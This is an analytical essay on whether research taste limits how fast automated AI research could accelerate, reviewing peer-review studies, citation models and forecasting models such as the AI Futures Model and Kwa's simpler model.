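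Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't bring different panels into agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. A scientist who sat on only one panel would therefore have been far too confident in its verdict.

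In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the NIH had funded. The average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, where 1 would mean that a second set of three reviewers gave the same results. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 between two individual reviewers, close to Carnes and Pier's figure.

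So little agreement limits how good the typical reviewer can be. If each reviewer's scores have a correlation of *r* with true merit and their errors are independent, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*² with each other. If *r*² is 0.08, *r* is about 0.28, which puts a single reviewer between the two weakest judges in the earlier selection table. If reviewers share some misconceptions, part of their agreement is error, and *r* is lower.

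Some of the disagreement may only be about how to use the scale. One of Pier's co-authors told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Reviewers may also disagree because they know different things, which is a reason to have several of them.

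Reviewers agree more at some other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research programme. The level of agreement in the NIH experiments is therefore probably near the low end.

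Choosing more expert reviewers may not help much. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. Part of the gap arose because the range of fundable scores was narrower than the range of unfundable ones. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined possible causes of disagreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise, in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects they found were small.

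### Scientists who succeed repeatedly

Most of these figures are averages over many reviewers, whereas the third premise is about exceptional individuals. Sinatra and colleagues (2016) looked for such individuals in citation records. Their model, which *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) also applies to careers outside science, gives the impact of a work as

*S* = *Q* × *p*

where *Q* is a fixed number for each person and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every work. Suppose a scientist with a *Q* of 10 writes three papers and the luck on them is 1, 2 and 20. The papers get 10, 20 and 200 citations. With the same luck, a scientist with a *Q* of 5 gets 5, 10 and 100. One great success could come from luck alone, so only a consistently strong record shows a high *Q*.

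The model fits the data well, and *Q* differs widely between people. This supports Hamming's view that luck can't explain why some scientists did several great things. But in the same records, a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If scientists chose better questions as they gained experience, and better questions brought more citations, their most-cited paper would tend to come late. Either taste improves less with practice than scientists think, or something else cancels the improvement.

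Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, doubts that the data show ability at all. He starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so that papers with many citations tend to gain more. The original model could not reproduce Sinatra and colleagues' findings, but his simulations of an upgraded version gave similar results. This means citation records alone can't rule out that success is random, though the model doesn't show that it is.

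Even if *Q* is real, it may not be taste. It covers anything that consistently makes one person's papers more cited than another's, such as good questions, careful execution, a well-funded laboratory, capable students or a famous name. The same model also describes careers outside science, which suggests that *Q* is a very general advantage. To isolate taste, researchers would have to hold execution and resources fixed, for example by asking many scientists to predict the results of the same experiments. Citation records don't separate taste from these other factors, so they are poor evidence for a tenfold gap in taste between good researchers and the best.

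### Choices that suit a career

Scientists may also know which experiments would be most valuable but choose others. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, modelled biomedical knowledge as a network and research as a series of experiments that uncover it. They compared the choices behind millions of articles published over 30 years with other ways of searching the network. Scientists had chosen conservatively, mostly staying close to molecules already known to be important. Riskier, less repetitive strategies would have uncovered the network faster, particularly in mature fields.

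*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* similarly reports that scientists connect only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and that they are quicker to connect facts that were already close together in the citation network. Earlier discoveries therefore guide where scientists look next, whether or not that is the best place to look.

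An invented example shows how sensible individual choices can produce this result. Suppose ten laboratories can each test either the same safe hypothesis, which has a 60% chance of being true, or one of many long shots, each with a 10% chance. If all ten test the safe hypothesis, the expected number of discoveries is 0.6. If one tests it and the other nine test different long shots, the expected number is 1.5. But as long as journals will publish ten versions of the safe result, each laboratory has a 60% chance of a paper if it tests the safe hypothesis and a 10% chance if it tests a long shot.

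Rzhetsky and colleagues' conclusion depends on measuring progress by the links uncovered, but some links matter far more than others. If central molecules are more important to health, scientists who stay close to them are partly showing good taste. The work is better evidence that scientists repeat one another too much than that they study the wrong molecules.

AstraZeneca is a clearer case of incentives overriding judgment. According to Krol, more than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their targets as late as the second part of Phase II, yet the projects had gone ahead. Hindsight may have contributed to some of these doubts. But the company rewarded teams for the number of compounds in testing, which gave them little reason to act on any doubts they had.

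### What is scarce

The evidence that good judges are rare is thin, mainly because hardly anyone has looked for them. Low average agreement doesn't rule them out. If one reviewer in twenty had an *r* of 0.8 and the rest had 0.25, the scores of two reviewers picked at random would correlate at only about 0.08. To find the exceptional reviewers, a funder would have to track individual reviewers over many proposals and check whether the same people kept being right. The grant studies described here did not do this.

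There is better evidence that most scientists have weak foresight, at least when choosing between proposals that are all good. This weakens the objection in one respect, because a newcomer would not have to match the best scientists to improve on the typical reviewer.

Incentives are a separate constraint. Scientists who can recognise a valuable long shot will still avoid it if their careers depend on a steady supply of papers. Funders and companies can change these incentives without finding people with better taste, as AstraZeneca did when it stopped rewarding teams for volume.

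## Models of research that count labour and experiments but not judgment

Economists often model research as production, with labour and equipment as inputs and progress as the output. Many forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself use such equations. Most of the equations have no term for judgment, but the quality of researchers' choices still affects how fast research goes, so its effect is included in some other number. What a forecast implies about AI copies that lack taste depends heavily on which number that is.

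### Ideas that get harder to find

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes software efficiency *S*, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. When *S* doubles, training a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power. In its simplest form the equation is

yearly increase in *S* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*

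where *R* is research effort and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *R* / *S*^*β*. If *β* is 0, steady effort produces steady percentage growth. If *β* is 1, the growth rate halves each time *S* doubles, so a company has to double its effort just to keep up its pace. A negative *β* would mean that each advance made the next one easier. Many versions also raise *R* to a power below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work.

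Researchers can estimate *β* by comparing how fast *R* and *S* have grown. If a company triples its effort every year and *S* also triples every year, *β* is about 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research.

### When AI supplies the effort

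Once AI systems do the research, *S* also affects *R*, because doubling *S* lets the same chips run about twice as many copies. If *R* grows in proportion to *S*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(1 − *β*), so progress speeds up if *β* is below 1.

If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* takes about 71% as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings would take about 3.4 times as long as the first doubling, though physical limits on efficiency would end the series well before that. If *β* is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new hardware.

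In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson argued that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled how such an explosion would unfold, again without new hardware, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a rival model with a separate term for research taste, Davidson and Houlden judge whether progress would accelerate mainly from the past trend in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance.

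Human researchers produced that trend, so extending it to AI copies assumes that the copies choose about as well as people did. Suppose instead that their hit rate is half as high, so each copy supplies half as much effort. Every doubling of *S* then takes twice as long, but *β* hasn't changed, so an acceleration that would have happened still happens. In a model like this, weak taste only causes a delay, which a company can avoid by running twice as many copies. The model is therefore no evidence against the objection that more AI copies can't make up for poor judgment, because it assumes that they can.

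Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation would affect the whole economy. Its equation for *S* has the same form but simplifies further by replacing research effort with total spending on software research. A million dollars therefore has the same effect whether it pays for a gifted researcher, a mediocre one or computer chips. *GATE* then multiplies *S* by raw computing power to get "effective compute", its only measure of AI capability.

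Epoch justifies this focus on computing power by citing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a field. This is a good reason to expect capability to follow computing power, but it doesn't show that the choice of experiment matters little. Researchers still had to find the general methods, and many spent years on methods that relied on their knowledge of the field instead.

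### A ceiling on extra labour

To represent a shortage of experiments, a model has to split research effort into labour *L* and experimental compute *C*. The usual formula is

*R* = [*a* × *C*^*m* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*m*]^(1/*m*)

where *a* is the weight on compute and *m* sets how easily one input can replace the other. At *m* = 1 they are interchangeable. If *m* is below 0, no amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *m*), which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Most of the argument about computing power has used this formula, as *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out.

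With equal weights and an *m* of −1, the formula simplifies to

*R* = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*L*)

If *C* and *L* both start at 1, research effort is also 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a thousand times raises it to 1.998. Without more compute, the company cannot double its research effort, however much labour it adds.

The table gives research effort for other values of *m*, with equal weights and compute fixed at 1.

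| *m* | Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

This formalises the worry that copies run out of useful things to do. The company with a fixed budget of 50 experiments is the extreme case, where *m* is so far below 0 that extra labour adds nothing.

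The table also shows why the question is hard to settle with data. Doubling labour raises research effort by 33% in the top row and 41% in the bottom row, a difference that is easy to miss in messy company records. With unlimited labour, research effort can at most double in the top row but has no ceiling in the bottom row.

### Whether computing power caps research

Epoch AI had no good estimate of *m* for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing, where a study had found an elasticity of 0.7. It argued that complementarity this strong would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson quotes the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and gives several reasons for rejecting it.

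Some of his reasons concern the borrowed estimate of *m*. Studies of *m* often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI copies could change it by a factor of thousands. Longer studies tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers also routinely run the same test on a much smaller scale, and a washing machine factory has no equivalent.

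Davidson also argues that if *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that experiments are only informative when they are close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend strictly on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have hidden the effect.

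He thinks the true *m* is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below ten times today's pace seems implausible to him. He bases that view on talking to AI researchers and listing what they could do with abundant labour, not on measurements. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute directly, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by buying much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily and that adding labour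 could keep raising research output even if compute were fixed.

They then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the largest models had grown so fast. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

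Neither result is reliable. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Epoch has since estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%.

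The need for compute can stop an acceleration even if it sets no ceiling on research effort. In the bottom row of the table, more labour always helps, but doubling it doesn't double research effort. If compute has a weight of two thirds, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%, and *β* has to be below about a third for the feedback to accelerate. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute this much weight cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third, which is below the level needed for acceleration. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. The results would be much better evidence than data from factories or company accounts.

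### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without more staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%, how much AI capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

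They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many benchmarks into one score. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first quantity, the ratio of these growth rates, at 1. The second is about 6.5, the number of points the index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

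Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 9% per point. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

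The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They use threefold yearly growth in software efficiency, but the highest estimate they cite is tenfold. If that estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than they assume, the threshold is higher than 15%.

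They discuss taste several times but leave it out of their equations and defer modelling it to future work. They mention "lack of taste" as a reason why human labour might remain a bottleneck, and they suggest that AI could speed up improvements that are easy to verify while vision and taste lag behind. Amdahl's law implies that if AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until someone improves the others.

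*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to representing the objection. In its model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and only humans can do some of them. Better technology lets each chip supply more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that need a human. If choosing the question is one of the human-only tasks, it remains a bottleneck until AI can do it, however many copies of the AI each chip can run. But the model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, and the choice of experiment matters most when that compute is scarce.

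### A better chooser and an extra pair of hands

Cunningham and colleagues convert quality into quantity when they count AI researchers. In their calculation, one more index point counts the same as 16% to 35% more copies. This is reasonable for execution, since a copy that writes code twice as fast does the work of two, but it is misleading for taste, because a copy with better taste chooses more informative experiments.

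Suppose a company has plenty of labour and little compute, with *L* at 1,000, *C* at 1 and *m* at −1. Its research effort is about 2, and doubling its labour leaves that almost unchanged. If its existing staff learn to choose experiments that are twice as informative, the effect is the same as running twice as many, and research effort rises to about 4. In a model that counts taste as labour, either change would produce almost no gain.

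Past growth rates can also hide differences in taste. If a company grows from 100 researchers to 300 in a year, and the newcomers choose half as well as the original staff, its headcount triples but its effective labour only doubles. If software efficiency also tripled that year and labour were the only input, using headcount would give a *β* of 1, but using effective labour would give about 0.63, low enough for an acceleration. If researchers were instead choosing better each year, using headcount would make ideas look easier to find than they are.

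Estimates of the elasticity can also reflect taste. Whitfill and Wu give more careful selection and design of experiments as a reason why labour might replace compute, so their estimates partly reflect how well the four companies' researchers chose their experiments. Davidson points out that economic estimates of *m* describe what happens when a company adds workers, not when its workers get smarter. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is more than even unlimited labour of ordinary quality could achieve with an *m* of −0.4.

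Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, better researchers are not equivalent to more researchers. Davidson concludes that *m* should be higher, but a higher *m* also makes ordinary labour look more useful. Raising it from −0.4 to −0.2 more than doubles the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour, from 4.9 to 10.4, even if all the new workers are copies with mediocre taste. No single value of *m* can represent a world in which a few researchers with excellent taste help enormously while a thousand mediocre copies hardly help.

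## Models that give research taste its own term

One way round this difficulty is to give research taste a separate term from labour and compute, as the AI Futures Model does. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development, published the model in December 2025. It treats adding copies of an AI and improving their judgment as having different effects, so it can describe a company that gains little from a thousand copies with mediocre judgment.

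### Experiment selection in AI 2027

The same group had already relied on taste in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems do nearly all of a leading company's coding in early 2027. About a year after coding is automated, they reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The group did not think faster coding could carry progress that far. Its reasoning, quoted in the forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, was that without better experiment selection a company would soon see sharply diminishing returns, because hardware is limited and experiments take time to run. The group therefore had to forecast how far AI would surpass humans at selecting experiments.

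The method was fairly crude. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up. With the median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this forecast influenced the story's spacing of coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence. Otherwise the group used it mainly to set out their reasoning, because changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work.

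### Taste times throughput

The AI Futures Model replaces those step-by-step estimates with equations. It keeps Jones's law, in which software efficiency *S* grows by *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R* a year, and splits research effort *R* into two factors:

*R* = *T* × *X*

*X* is experiment throughput, the number of experiments the company completes in a given time. *T* is the average research taste of whoever chooses the experiments, measured by how much value they get from each experiment. Doubling *T* has the same effect on progress as completing twice as many experiments.

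Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher who visited the group, summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model calculates throughput from coding labour and experimental compute, using the usual labour-and-compute formula. The median estimate of *m* is about −0.155, so each input can partly replace the other. Both have diminishing returns because the model raises coding labour to the power of 0.5 and compute to the power of 0.65. Multiplying coding labour by 100 therefore has the effect of multiplying it by 10, and multiplying compute by 10 has the effect of multiplying it by about 4.5.

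If the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed, ten times the coding labour raises throughput by about 73%, and a thousand times raises it about 4.5-fold. The model's figures for human taste imply that research effort would rise about 3.4-fold if every researcher instead had the taste of the best one in a thousand. Getting the same gain from coding would take about 230 times as much labour.

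The comparison depends heavily on the weights. In this example, unlimited coding labour would raise throughput almost 90-fold, but Kwa reports a 90% range of 2 to 201 for the model. If the true figure is near 2, no amount of coding could match that improvement in taste.

### A human scale for AI taste

The model assigns an AI system a value of *T* using a scale for human researchers. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation makes a researcher's experiments about 1.5 times as valuable.

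The AI's position on this scale depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Every tenfold increase in effective compute moves the AI up by the same number of standard deviations. Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.5, every tenfold increase also multiplies taste by a fixed amount. The AI's taste is therefore proportional to

(training compute × *S*)^*k*

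where *k* is how many times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If *k* is 0.25, taste doubles when effective compute grows 16-fold.

The AI then replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and *T* is the average taste of the resulting mix of people and AI. With only human researchers, the average is about 1.09, slightly above the median because a few people are much better than the rest. The table shows how *T* changes if each replaced researcher is counted as having the AI's level of taste.

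| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste | Company average *T* | Gain over humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.66 | 1.11 | 2% |
| At the median | 1.00 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |

An AI with below-average taste hardly changes the average, however many copies the company runs, because the copies can add only coding labour. This expresses as an equation the objection's fourth premise, that adding workers without judgment doesn't add judgment. But in the model, the fifth premise, that AI lacks taste, holds only temporarily. Once the AI has better taste than most of the staff, the average follows the AI's taste, which keeps rising with effective compute.

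### From automated coding to automated research

The model has a milestone for each of the two abilities. An Automated Coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. More precisely, if it were available today, a company that gave it 5% of its compute and removed all its human coders would progress as fast as one with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in taste, which makes all the company's human researchers unnecessary.

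The time from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when it masters coding, and how fast its taste then improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, when AI speeds up coding about tenfold, its taste matches that of the median researcher at an AI company. He says this sounds about right.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder around 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher about a year later. Lifland's median for full coding automation was mid-2032. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened, and Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the Automated Coder to an earlier date.

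A "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, this system is 9.3 above it, and its experiments are worth about 51 times the median researcher's (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7).

### When better taste alone makes progress accelerate

A company that has automated all its research could in principle enter a loop in which better taste leads to more efficient software, which leads to AI with better taste. If this loop makes progress faster and faster without extra compute or better coding, the model's creators call it a *taste-only singularity*. They think that if AI progress ever accelerates without new hardware, improvements in taste will be the main cause.

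The condition for it follows from the equations. The yearly increase in software efficiency is

*S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*

If compute and throughput are fixed, *X* is constant and effective compute grows only because *S* does, so *T* is proportional to *S*^*k*. The yearly increase is then proportional to *S*^(1 − *β* + *k*). Dividing by *S* gives a growth rate proportional to

*S*^(*k* − *β*)

The exponent depends on how much each improvement in software adds to the AI's taste (*k*) and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find (*β*). Progress accelerates only if *k* is greater than *β*.

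If *β* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.2, so each doubling of *S* takes about 87% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, progress is four times as fast as at the start. An endless series of doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first, although limits on how good software and taste can get would end it sooner. If *k* is 0.2 instead, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(−0.1), so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and after ten doublings progress is half as fast as at the start. The AI's taste keeps improving in both cases, but with the lower *k* it doesn't improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

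The model's documentation measures the loop by doublings of how much AI speeds up research. With throughput fixed, that speed-up doubles whenever taste does. For taste to double, *S* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*k*), so each doubling of taste takes

2^(*β*/*k* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. For its median case, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the formula 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), which has exactly this form with *β* = 0.315 and *k* = 0.248. It comes to 1.21, matching the statement that each doubling takes 20% longer.

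The table compares this case with the two worked examples.

| | *k* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.2, *β* = 0.3 | Median case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in *S* needed to double taste | 4-fold | 32-fold | 16-fold |
| Length of each doubling of *S*, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the last | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings of *S* | 4 times the initial rate | half | 63% |

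The median case falls just short of a taste-only singularity. Taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of the simulations that use Lifland's settings and allow for uncertainty in the parameters. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the median case of the *AI 2027* forecast.

Superintelligence can still arrive quickly without such a singularity, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving. According to Kwa's summary, the median simulation takes five years to go from Automated Coder to superintelligence. The simulations give a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

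A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gives a historical reason to doubt that such loops lead to accelerating progress. Better computers have helped engineers design better chips since the 1970s, yet the number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly steady percentage rate. This is only weak evidence about the taste-only singularity, because computers took over only part of chip design, while that singularity starts after AI has taken over all of AI research.

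### Where the numbers come from

The model's creators say that only some of its parameter values have empirical grounding and the rest are intuitive guesses. Whether taste can sustain an acceleration depends on three parameters: how widely human researchers differ in taste, how fast AI moves up the human scale, and *β*. The first two together determine *k*.

The median value of *k* implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's research taste by about 1.35 standard deviations. At that rate, an AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best in a thousand. A taste-only singularity would need about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The median estimate falls short of that, but a fairly small increase in it would reverse the conclusion.

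The figure for human researchers matters just as much. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated a similar gap between the best and the median at six times. Using 6 in place of 3.7 raises *k* to about 0.34, just above *β*, and produces a singularity in the median case. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 6 covers all of a researcher's abilities, not just taste. But the change shows how much the model's result depends on a few people's guesses about their colleagues.

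The estimate of how fast AI moves up the scale has a different weakness, which is that it uses real data about other abilities. It is based on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. The change to this method seems to account for most of the drop in the chance of a fast takeoff since *AI 2027*. Progress through the human range is easiest to track on tasks where answers are easy to score, and AI may improve faster at those tasks than at open-ended judgment. TasteVal, which tests how well AI models choose experiments, could replace the guess with a measurement.

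Kwa also questions whether the scale means anything far above the human range. He has no idea whether a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times as good. One of the model's creators replied that an exponential scale is a good approximation near the human range and that the full model limits taste further up. A survey of 12 people supports the approximation near the human range. Their answers implied that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But the creator who replied advises treating the survey with great caution, and no survey of human researchers can show what happens beyond the best of them.

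Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of what happens afterwards. He doesn't expect much new evidence about the later stages within a year, and he thinks disputes about how to model them matter more for now than the exact parameter values.

### Leaders, mixed teams and cheaper experiments

Averaging the staff's taste treats researchers as if they chose their experiments independently. Kwa objects that the best researchers matter more than the average implies, because they can set the direction for everyone else. If three of a company's thousand researchers have a taste of 3.7, they contribute only about 1% of its total taste in the model, but in a real company they might decide what the other 997 work on.

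If leaders mattered this much, an AI with the taste of the median researcher would add much less than the model's 12%, because it would replace people who already follow better judges. The effect would become large quite suddenly once an AI surpassed the leaders. The condition for a taste-only singularity would stay the same, because it applies after AI has replaced everyone, but the stage before that could go quite differently.

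One of the model's creators accepted the point. The group had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to include how much experimental compute each person and AI controls, which would make the model much more complicated.

The objection is strongest for the choice of question. Most members of a group choose some experiments every week, so their average taste is a reasonable summary of how well the group chooses experiments, but a few leaders usually decide which question everybody works on. A single number for taste also can't represent an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments and mediocre at choosing questions.

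The same reply acknowledges that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other. If people and AI make different mistakes, a mixed team could choose better than either alone, even when the AI is slightly worse than the people. The model would then understate the value of AI while the two are close. It would also leave out a drawback of replacing everyone, since copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes.

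Kwa also doubts that taste and throughput are fully separate. A superhuman researcher might find ways to get the same answer from a smaller experiment, and Kwa isn't sure whether this would count as better taste or as a reduction in the compute an experiment needs. The distinction makes little difference to the growth rate, since either would let the company learn more from the same chips, but it matters for measuring taste and putting the result into the model.

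### Leaving the term out again

Kwa responded to the complexity of the AI Futures Model by building a simpler one. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, published it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and no separate term for taste.

Its main variable is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans do the rest, and Kwa assumes they are always the bottleneck. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1% and get through it 100 times as fast. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns in the model. In the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, this hundredfold gain raises research output less than threefold, and growth in computing power contributes more than growth in labour does.

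The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that AI could transform research within about ten years even without superhuman taste or the full automation of coding. He made several of his assumptions conservative, but he built the model in only about 15 hours and describes its parameters as educated guesses. He also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do almost any given share of research tasks. Someone who thinks taste will stay scarce could reply that choosing what to work on is among the last few per cent of tasks and determines the value of the rest.

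Kwa leaves taste out because it may not be a separate skill at first. A programmer planning a code change already has to decide what to try and in which order, and planning a month of experiments may need more of the same ability. On this view, AI would acquire early research taste as it learned to handle longer coding tasks.

He accepts that this simplification limits his model, which predicts when AI will automate research but not how fast progress would be afterwards. If superhuman taste made AI research many times more efficient, progress could be much faster than he predicts. So the taste term matters more for forecasting what happens once AI does all research tasks than for forecasting when it will do most of them.

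### Taste as a stock that loses value

Oliver Sourbut, who wrote *You Can't Skip Exploration*, has a more basic objection to the AI Futures Model. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he complains that the model treats taste as a generic competence. He thinks taste is a learned feel for how informative an experiment will be, and that people and machines can acquire it only by observing experiments, directly or through textbooks, notes and conversations with experts.

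He compares taste to a stock. A research team adds to it by learning from experiments. How much the team adds depends on throughput and on how much it learns from each result, which he calls sample efficiency. The stock loses value as research moves on, because intuitions formed on old problems apply less well to new ones. For instance, a researcher whose instincts came entirely from small models might reject a training method that works only on large ones.

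Suppose a team gains 10 units of taste a month from its experiments and loses 5% of its accumulated taste a month as the field changes. Its taste settles at 200 units, where the gain and the loss are equal. If the field starts to change twice as fast and the team still gains 10 units a month, it loses 10% a month and its taste falls towards 100 units. To stay at 200, it has to run twice as many experiments or learn twice as much from each.

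On this account, reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a useful initial stock of taste, but not a continuing supply. Sourbut suspects that extra reasoning about which experiments to run also has sharply diminishing returns until new results come in, though he says he isn't sure.

The stock account changes the condition for a taste-only singularity. The following equation is an illustration, not Sourbut's own:

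yearly change in *T* = *a* × *X* − *d* × *g* × *T*

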